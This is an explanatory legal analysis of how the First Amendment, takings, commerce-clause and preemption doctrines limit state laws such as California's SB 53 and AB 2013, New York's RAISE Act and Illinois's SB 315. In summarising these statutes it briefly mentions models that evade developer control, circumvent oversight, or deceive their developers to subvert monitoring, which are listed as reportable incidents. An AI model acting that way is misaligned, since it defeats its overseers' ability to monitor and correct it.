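# Constitutional and preemption limits on US state laws that compel AI disclosures

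## What the state AI disclosure laws require and which limits apply to them

Most US rules that require AI developers to disclose information about their models come from the states. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump had warned them not to.

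Four statutes matter most for disclosure. California's AB 2013 (September 2024) requires AI developers to describe their training data. Three later laws address catastrophic risks from the most powerful models: California's SB 53 (September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) and Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026). All four require private companies to disclose information in writing to the public or a state office. Several limits on state power may therefore apply to them: the constitutional protections of speech and property, the rule against state interference with interstate commerce, and the supremacy of federal law.

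### The three laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), was the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a substantial amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with text that follows California's almost clause by clause. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does much the same and adds audits.

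The shared definitions determine who must comply. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A frontier developer is any person or company that has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

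The table compares the three laws with AB 2013. A safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework," is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A safety incident report is a notice to a state office after a dangerous event involving a frontier model.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AB 2013 (California) |
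|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Frontier developers; most duties only for large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as SB 53 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians, whatever their size |
| Published | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit report | Summary of training data |
| Sent to a state office | Safety incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Same, plus an ownership statement | Same, plus an ownership statement | Nothing |
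| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Same | Same | No provision |
| Main penalty, at most | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the text |
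| Enforcer of that penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | None in the text |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2026 |

The effective date of SB 53 is not in the act, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives it in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Lawmakers in California and New York justified their laws with nearly the same finding, that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but not all of them provided information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a further aim of California's law, which is to gather evidence for deciding what to regulate later. Companies hold most of the technical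 expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it.

All three laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. Bias, misinformation and offensive output are therefore covered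 only if they contribute to harm on that scale through one of the listed kinds of incident.

A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework on its website, and the framework must cover ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. None of the three legislatures prescribed the thresholds or the mitigations, but each made the compelled framework binding. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework commits a violation that carries the same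 civil penalty as a failure to publish.

New York's version requires somewhat more detail. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must give a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers may include all this in a system card or model card, the technical document customarily published with a new model. The report can therefore contain both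 undisputed facts, such as the release date, and a company's own judgment about whether its product could contribute to mass death. Courts treat these two kinds of statement differently when they review compelled speech.

Other information goes to the state alone. Four kinds of event trigger a safety incident report:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
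- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has been harmed. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain statement of what happened. Developers send it to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe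 that an incident has occurred.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months unless they set or agree to another schedule. All three states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from their public-records laws, but officials can still share incident reports with other parts of government. When they do, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, while New York's office "may" consider it.

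The developer itself decides what to redact from published documents, within the grounds listed in the table. It must describe the character of each redaction, justify it as far as possible without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

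New York and Illinois, unlike California, will require large frontier developers to disclose their owners, which has little to do with model safety. From January 2027, no such developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and a publicly traded company everyone who owns 50% or more. Both must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. New York's office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements in its regulations, so developers there could have to disclose more than the act lists.

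Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor may see unredacted material, under security rules that the developer sets, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

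California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, and New York's act has no such provisions. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both provide for an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the Illinois channel as an advance on California's law.

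The large penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, though smaller ones must also produce transparency and incident reports. Private citizens cannot sue for these penalties. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits, while California lets only its Attorney General seek the penalties but separately allows employees to sue over retaliation.

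California may soon expand SB 53. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). None of this is law yet, and the shutdown power would regulate conduct, which raises different questions from a duty to disclose.

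### California's training-data law

AB 2013 is shorter and broader. Its text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one, for instance through fine-tuning that materially changes its performance. A small firm that adapts another company's model may therefore have to make its own disclosure. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, whether or not the developer charges for use.

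The developer must post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The summary must cover at least twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, and the number of data points, which can be given as a range. The items also include whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data (data that a computer generated from other data). Systems whose sole purpose is security or the operation of aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to a federal entity.

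AB 2013 lacks several provisions found in the later laws, including a confidential channel to a state office and a clause that lets developers redact trade secrets. Developers' main protection against having to reveal valuable detail is the phrase "high-level summary," which the legislature did not define.

### Where the limits come from

The First Amendment names only Congress, but since *Gitlow v. New York* (1925) the Supreme Court has applied its protection of speech to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. That protection includes a right not to speak. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag, and later decisions extended the rule against compelled speech to companies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) applies this rule to AI, reasoning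 that a government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products. Such a law can still be valid. Courts may review it under a very strict test or a quite lenient one, and the choice of test often decides the case.

The Fifth Amendment, which applies to the states through the Fourteenth, bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. A company that must publish a trade secret under a state disclosure law may therefore have a claim that the state has taken its property.

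The dormant commerce clause is a limit that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over commerce among the states. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it unduly, even where Congress has not acted. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) read the doctrine broadly, arguing that Congress's inaction gives states no authority to fill the gap with sweeping AI laws. Both write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. There is dispute over how strictly the doctrine limits state laws that treat local and out-of-state firms alike.

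Then there is federal law itself. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and preemption is the resulting displacement of the state rule. It takes three forms:

- Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a certain subject, as it did for airline prices, routes and services in 1978.
- Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so complete, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room at all; the registration of foreign nationals is the standard example.
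- Conflict preemption occurs when nobody could obey both the federal and the state rule, or when the state rule stands in the way of what Congress set out to achieve.

Express preemption depends mainly on the wording of the federal statute. Field and conflict preemption leave more to judges, who must infer what Congress intended from the statute and its purpose. All three require a valid federal law, usually an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency issued under authority from Congress.

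The three frontier laws include provisions for future federal law. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", which adds little, since a preempted provision has no force anyway. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. Each state can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. In California and New York, this covers only incident reporting. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. These provisions reduce the risk that a developer will face incompatible state and federal reporting duties, but Congress could still displace the state laws altogether.

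Congress can change some of these limits but not others. It can authorize state laws that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily, and it can decide how much state law to preempt. It cannot authorize a state to violate the First Amendment, which would also restrict a federal disclosure law.

### How a challenge works

A developer that faces a fine for refusing to publish a required document can usually sue before the state tries to punish it. It must show a credible threat of enforcement, a standard the Supreme Court applied in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). States are immune from most suits in federal court, so the developer sues the official who enforces the law, typically the attorney general, and seeks an order against that person. The developer can instead wait and raise the Constitution as a defence when the state sues for a penalty, but it then risks paying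 the penalty if it loses.

A trade association can sue for its members when at least one member could have sued alone, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. No single company then has to put its name on the complaint. The federal government can also sue a state, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

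The plaintiff must also decide whether to claim that the law is invalid in general (a facial challenge) or invalid as the state enforces it against one party (an as-applied challenge). A developer brings a facial challenge if it argues that no state may compel anyone to publish a risk assessment. If it argues that the law would force it to reveal one particular secret about its own datasets, the challenge is as-applied, and the evidence will be about that company.

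Facial challenges are harder to win. Ordinarily the challenger must show that the law would be invalid in every application. The standard is easier to meet in speech cases, but the Supreme Court tightened its use in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A court must first determine the full range of what the law covers, and may strike it down on its face only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. If a statute requires companies to disclose both a release date and an assessment of catastrophic risk, the court must consider the different duties and the different companies that owe them before striking down the whole statute.

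Litigation can take years, so challengers usually ask at the start for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement during the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In First Amendment cases, the likelihood of success tends to decide whether the court grants the injunction, because courts regard even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm.

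At this stage, a judge predicts the outcome from a limited record and may reach a different conclusion after hearing the evidence. The losing side can appeal immediately. In March 2026, a federal judge denied a request by xAI, the developer of Grok, to suspend AB 2013. The law stayed in effect, but Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win.

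A successful plaintiff may win protection only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts likely have no power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs before them need. That case concerned a federal order, but its reasoning rests on the general powers of federal courts. If one developer obtains an injunction, a state may still be able to enforce the same duty against its competitors, at least until an appeals court sets a precedent that binds the lower courts in its region. An order in favour of a trade association, however, can cover its members.

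When a court finds part of a state statute invalid, state law determines whether the rest can survive, a question known as severability. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each have a severability clause, and SB 315 relies on Illinois's general severability statute. The clause in California's SB 53 covers invalid applications as well as invalid provisions. Under such clauses, a court could, for instance, block the duty to publish a risk assessment but leave the confidential incident reports in force. AB 2013 has no severability clause, but California courts can still sever an invalid part if the remainder is complete in itself and the legislature would have passed it alone.

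A state can enforce its AI disclosure law until a court blocks it or valid federal law displaces it. A pending lawsuit, a bill in Congress, or a presidential order that merely expresses disapproval of state regulation does not suspend the law. A developer that stops complying because it expects to win in court risks penalties if it loses.

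## How courts choose a First Amendment test for compelled disclosures

A judge reviewing a compelled disclosure asks up to four questions, and the answers determine how much the state must prove to keep its law.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law compel speech? | Rational-basis review, which asks only whether the law is a rational way to address the problem | Go to the next question |
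| Is the speech commercial? | Strict scrutiny | Go to the next question |
| Is the disclosure purely factual and uncontroversial? | Central Hudson test | Zauderer test; go to the next question |
| Is the disclosure justified, and not unduly burdensome? | The law fails the Zauderer test | The law stands |

Sokhansanj and Arnold say in general terms that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, can survive the Central Hudson test, and mostly survive once a court decides that the Zauderer test applies. The high survival rate under Zauderer makes that test look slightly more lenient than it is, because a court applies it only after finding that the disclosure is plain and accurate.

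### Does the law compel speech?

A law can involve words and still be treated as a regulation of conduct. Malpractice law makes doctors liable for bad advice, and a state can require a surgeon to explain an operation's risks before the patient consents. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court majority treated such rules as regulations of professional conduct that burden speech only incidentally. The Congressional Research Service warns that speech and conduct are hard to tell apart and that the Court has not often used this doctrine to uphold a law. A state that orders a company to write and publish a document will struggle to defend the order as a regulation of conduct.

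A law that compels a disclosure is content-based because it dictates what the speaker must say. The Supreme Court presumes that content-based laws are unconstitutional unless the state proves that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts therefore start with this test, known as strict scrutiny, and the state must persuade them to apply a more lenient one.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *NIFLA* for four justices, objected to presuming a law invalid because it compels a particular message. He wrote that virtually every disclosure law does this, including securities rules, requirements for signs that show where the stairs are, and hospitals' duty to tell parents about child car seats. He warned that presuming all these laws invalid would let judges strike down the ones they dislike. The majority answered that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings,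 or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Breyer replied that the majority had given no reasoned way to tell which laws fell into these categories.

### Is the speech commercial?

To avoid strict scrutiny, a state usually tries to show that the compelled speech is commercial. The Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980) defines commercial speech both as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience and as speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the first definition would include a labour leader's call to strike or an economist's dissertation on the money supply, and that the second might be somewhat too narrow. Courts have never fully settled on a definition, and in doubtful cases they also consider three factors from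 *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

*Central Hudson* arose from the fuel shortage of 1973, when New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It kept the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased. The Court gave two reasons why a government may regulate the content of such speech at all: sellers know their products and market well enough to judge whether a statement is accurate, and the profit motive makes commercial speech hard to deter. It then set out four requirements:

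1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading; otherwise the First Amendment doesn't protect it.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The regulation must directly advance that interest.
4. The regulation must not be more extensive than necessary.

The ban met the second and third requirements, since saving energy was important and advertising increases demand. It failed the fourth because the regulator had banned even advertisements for devices that might save energy, such as heat pumps, and had not shown that a narrower rule would be inadequate. The Court suggested that the regulator could, for example, require utilities to include information in their advertisements about the relative efficiency and expense of what they were selling. The decision that created the intermediate test thus treated a compelled disclosure as a milder substitute for a ban. The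 Court later relaxed the fourth requirement in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), holding that the government needs a reasonable fit between means and ends, not the least restrictive means available.

A statement can be commercial speech even if its subject is politically contested. The *Central Hudson* majority noted that many, if not most, products have some link to the environment, energy, economic policy or health, and declined to give advertisements full protection on that ground. But a utility's direct comments on public issues receive full protection. A company's description of its product and its opinion on a public question can therefore face different tests even when both appear in the same document. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that two kinds of compelled company report, one on content moderation and one on online risks to children,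 were not commercial speech, and applied strict scrutiny to both.

### Is the disclosure purely factual and uncontroversial?

The Zauderer test comes from a dispute over a lawyer's advertisement. In 1982, Ohio lawyer Philip Zauderer advertised in newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but it did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio publicly reprimanded him for this omission, and also for using a drawing of the device and offering legal advice.

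In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, the Supreme Court (1985) rejected the objections to the drawing and the advice but upheld the reprimand for the omission. Zauderer had argued that courts should apply the same test to a duty to disclose as to a ban on speech. The Court disagreed, because Ohio had only required lawyers to give somewhat more information than they might otherwise have given. The First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because of its value to consumers, so a seller's interest in withholding accurate facts about its services is "minimal". The Court held that a disclosure rule is valid if it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

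Under this standard, the state has much less to prove. Ohio did not have to show that no less restrictive rule would work, or that its rule addressed the whole problem. It also did not need a survey to show that readers would be misled, because it was obvious that many people do not distinguish "fees" from "costs".

In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court used the words "purely factual and uncontroversial" to describe what Ohio had required, but did not repeat them in its holding. This left room to treat "uncontroversial" as adding little to "factual". The Ninth Circuit (2017) did so in its first ruling on a Berkeley ordinance about phone radiation, reading "uncontroversial" to refer to the statement's accuracy rather than its effect on the audience.

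The Supreme Court ended that reading a year later in *NIFLA*. California had passed a law aimed at crisis pregnancy centres, which offer services to pregnant women and try to dissuade them from abortion. Licensed clinics had to post or hand out a notice saying that the state had public programmes providing free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and giving a telephone number. Nobody disputed the notice's accuracy, but the Court held by five votes to four that the lenient Zauderer test did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because it mentioned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

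The majority didn't need to apply strict scrutiny because it found that the notice would fail even an intermediate test. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, yet it had exempted most of the nearly 1,000 community clinics that served them. The state could also have advertised its programmes itself. Fowler's *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures* describes how the decision made "uncontroversial" a question about subject matter, and calls the standard for public-health disclosures unsettled. Companies that oppose a disclosure law now have a reason to argue that its topic is disputed, and for many risks they can find experts who will say so.

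### How courts have applied the test to product warnings

After *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court sent the Berkeley case back for reconsideration. The city's ordinance required phone retailers to tell customers that the federal government sets exposure guidelines for radio-frequency radiation, that a person who carries a phone in a pocket or bra may exceed them, and that the manual explains safe use. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit again refused to block the ordinance in *CTIA-The Wireless Ass'n v. City of Berkeley*. Judge William Fletcher, writing for the majority, found each sentence of the notice true. He agreed with the industry that no evidence in the record proved phones dangerous, but thought this irrelevant because federal regulators knew it when they set the limits with a wide safety margin. The majority read *NIFLA* narrowly, reasoning that a factual statement does not become controversial just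 because someone can tie it to a controversy. It considered the clinics' notice in *NIFLA* different because that notice had forced them to take sides in a heated political dispute and contradict their own mission.

Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought this approach missed the overall message, that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe. True sentences can still mislead if the evidence doesn't support that message. She also said that people stop believing warnings when governments require too many about minor risks.

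Later Ninth Circuit panels came closer to her view. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". One such chemical is acrylamide, which forms when some foods are fried or baked. In 2022 the court upheld an order barring new lawsuits to enforce the warning for acrylamide, because reputable scientists disagreed about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in humans. A trial judge made the ban on enforcement permanent in May 2025.

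The Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) extended this reasoning to glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, which automatically triggered California's warning. The US Environmental Protection Agency, California's scientists and regulators elsewhere had concluded that it posed no such hazard. Judge Consuelo Callahan's majority opinion found the standard warning misleading because an ordinary reader would not guess the special legal meaning of "known". She also found it controversial, both because the science was disputed and because the warning made sellers convey a message at odds with their business.

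California had offered longer versions of the warning, including one that accurately reported both the international agency's conclusion and the EPA's contrary one. The majority rejected every version because each conveyed the overall message that glyphosate is unsafe. It then applied the Central Hudson test, which the warning failed because the state could spread the message itself. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented, objecting that the majority had judged the latest warning by its general impression without checking whether its contents were accurate.

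The phone and glyphosate rulings are difficult to reconcile on their reasoning alone. Both notices reported what an official body had said about a possible but unproven danger. The best distinction is that federal regulators already required phone manuals to include the advice in Berkeley's notice, while the federal regulator of glyphosate rejected the state's conclusion. A state that compels a risk warning is therefore in a much stronger position if it can cite an existing expert consensus, or at least a federal rule with the same content.

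Scientific consensus supported the graphic cigarette warnings that the Food and Drug Administration ordered in 2020. The order required tobacco companies to print one of 11 warnings, each with a colour picture of a disease or other harm from smoking, across the top half of the front and back of every pack. A Texas trial judge held that the pictures were open to interpretation and so not purely factual. The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024). It held that a picture can be factual even if it provokes strong feelings. It also held that a factual statement is uncontroversial if there is no good-faith scientific dispute about its truth and it is not an integral part of a live political or moral conflict. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2024, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. In January 2025 the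 trial judge postponed the warnings again on a ground unrelated to free speech.

### Is the disclosure justified, and not unduly burdensome?

A disclosure requirement can fail the Zauderer test even if the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial. *NIFLA* also concerned a second notice, which required unlicensed pregnancy centres to state that they had no medical licence and no licensed provider on staff. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the Zauderer test applied, because California would have lost even under it. Under that test, the state must prove that a disclosure remedies a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical" and that it extends no further than reasonably necessary. California had no evidence that women mistook these centres for licensed clinics.

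The Court also found the burden too great. The notice had to appear in all advertising, in as many as 13 languages in some counties, so a billboard with the two words "Choose Life" would have needed 29 words of government text around them. It further objected that the law singled out a curiously narrow group of speakers. The law covered a centre offering pregnancy tests but not a business across the street selling non-prescription contraceptives.

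The size of a notice matters for the same reason. In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges blocked a health warning that had to fill at least 20% of certain advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city had not shown that the warning would leave room for the advertiser's own message. Berkeley's notice passed because, according to the Ninth Circuit, a retailer could comply with one letter-sized poster or a small handout and could add its own comments. The Fifth Circuit, however, accepted cigarette warnings covering half of each pack, so no fixed percentage makes a warning unlawful.

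These cases involve government-required text that crowds out a company's own words. The objection is weaker against an AI disclosure law that requires a document on the company's website, because the document doesn't displace the company's other speech. A developer would have to argue that the requirement discourages speech in some other way, or that the state cannot identify a real harm.

### The dispute over the scope of the Zauderer test

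Ohio's rule corrected a misleading advertisement, and judges disagree about how far the test reaches beyond that setting. There are three main readings.

The broadest reading applies the Zauderer test to factual disclosures by businesses generally, for any substantial state purpose. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in New York, took this view in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), where it upheld Vermont's labels for products containing mercury although no seller had deceived anyone. The D.C. Circuit did the same for country-of-origin labels on meat in *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014). In the appeal over California's training-data law, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief likewise asks for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The Institute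 reasons, as the Supreme Court did in *Zauderer* in 1985, that people need information about products to make informed choices and that often only the companies have it.

This argument explains the result in *Zauderer* well, since a fact's value to a buyer doesn't depend on whether the seller has lied. It is weaker when the audience is regulators or researchers rather than customers. Even under the broad reading, the Second Circuit does not accept consumer curiosity alone as a sufficient interest, and the Ninth Circuit requires a substantial interest.

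A middle reading treats the *Zauderer* test as an exception within commercial speech law. In the glyphosate case, the Ninth Circuit said that a state compelling commercial speech must meet the *Central Hudson* test unless it first shows that the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial. Justice William Brennan had gone further in his 1985 partial dissent in *Zauderer*. He accepted the "reasonably related" standard only on the understanding that disclosures must still directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than reasonably necessary. Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, took a similar position in the meat-labelling case. He agreed that the labels were valid, but wrote that the government needed a substantial interest and that the conditions in *Zauderer* were far stricter than rational-basis review.

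*NIFLA* supports this reading because the Supreme Court described the lenient standard there as one for "certain contexts" and put the burden of proof on the state. The 1985 majority had Brennan's argument before it and declined to adopt it, which counts against his version. The broad and middle readings usually lead to the same result for a plain fact about a product. They differ when it is unclear whether a disclosure is factual, because a judge who sees the lenient standard as an exception has more reason to resolve the doubt against the state.

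The narrowest reading would confine the test to rules that correct misleading commercial speech. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2019), a libertarian law firm, urged the Supreme Court to adopt this reading when the phone industry appealed the Berkeley ruling. The Ninth Circuit lists Judges Friedland, Kim Wardlaw and Jacqueline Nguyen among the judges who opposed extending the test beyond deception. The literal 1985 holding supports them because it refers to preventing deception of consumers. The Supreme Court repeated that wording in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), another case about lawyers' advertising.

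The D.C. Circuit answered that the Court naturally phrased the rule in terms of deception because both cases happened to involve deceptive advertisements. *NIFLA* also lends some support to a wider scope, since many of the health and safety warnings it left alone do not correct a false claim by a seller. That support is limited because the majority did not specify which test makes those warnings valid. The foundation claimed in its brief that the Third, Fifth and Seventh Circuits disagreed with the Ninth. This is hard to maintain, at least for the Fifth, after the cigarette case, in which that court applied the *Zauderer* test to a rule meant to improve public understanding of smoking's dangers.

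If the narrowest reading prevailed, most AI disclosure laws would not qualify for the lenient test, because they do not address any particular misleading advertisement. Courts would not necessarily strike them down. Disclosures that count as commercial speech would move to the Central Hudson test, which Judge Jesus Bernal chose for California's training-data law in March 2026. The state would then need evidence that the disclosure helps and that the law requires no more than it should.

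### What *Moody v. NetChoice* requires of a facial challenge

The four questions apply to a particular disclosure by a particular speaker. A company that brings a facial challenge must answer them for everything the law covers, because *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) requires the court to weigh the law's invalid applications against its valid ones. In *Moody*, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts and required them to explain removals to the users affected. One appeals court had mostly ruled for NetChoice and another had ruled against it. All nine justices agreed to set aside both decisions because neither court had examined the full range of activities the laws might regulate.

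The parties had argued mainly about services such as Facebook's news feed and YouTube's homepage, but the laws might also have covered direct messages, email or online marketplaces. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion requires courts to ask, for each covered service, whether the duty to explain removals unduly burdens expression. Kagan cited *Zauderer* for this standard, although the case involved no misleading advertisement. The citation gives the broad reading some support, but the Court did not apply the test, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that it should reconsider *Zauderer*.

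*Moody* makes it harder to get a preliminary injunction against an entire law. The challenger needs evidence of how the law affects different companies, and may have to produce it before any company has tried to comply. The challenger needs much less evidence if the law imposes the same objectionable duty on every company it covers. For this reason, the Ninth Circuit accepted a facial challenge in 2024 to the risk-report requirement in California's children's code.

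### A worked example: the training cut-off date

Suppose a state required every developer that offers an AI model to its residents to publish the model's training cut-off date, the date of the most recent data used to train it. A model without a search tool usually lacks information about later events.

The law compels speech because it makes the developer publish a statement, on a subject the state has chosen, that the developer might have preferred to leave out. The duty is not incidental to a rule about how to train models, so rational-basis review is unavailable and the state must show that the speech is commercial.

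A court could probably treat a required statement of a model's knowledge cutoff date as commercial speech, because the date describes a product and may help a customer choose between two models. The developer's best counterargument would be that a line on a website doesn't propose a sale. If a court agreed and applied strict scrutiny, the law would likely fail, since helping consumers compare products is useful but hardly a compelling state interest. This argument is stronger for a university that gives a model away for research than for a company that charges a subscription.

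A training cut-off date is factual, and the developer can check it against its own records. Unlike the abortion notice in *NIFLA*, it concerns the developer's own product and involves no scientific or moral dispute. But developers often train a model on a large body of text up to one date and then refine it with newer examples, so "cut-off" could mean either date. If the statute used the word in a technical sense that ordinary readers would misunderstand, developers could raise the objection that defeated "known" in the cancer warnings. The statute could avoid this problem by defining the term or allowing developers to list both dates.

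The state must then point to a real harm, for instance with evidence that people rely on outdated answers about medicines or tax rules. One line on a website is a light burden, especially if the developer may add that its model can search the internet. A rule that put the date in large type above every answer would be much easier to challenge. The one-line requirement should pass the Zauderer test on both the broad and the middle reading.

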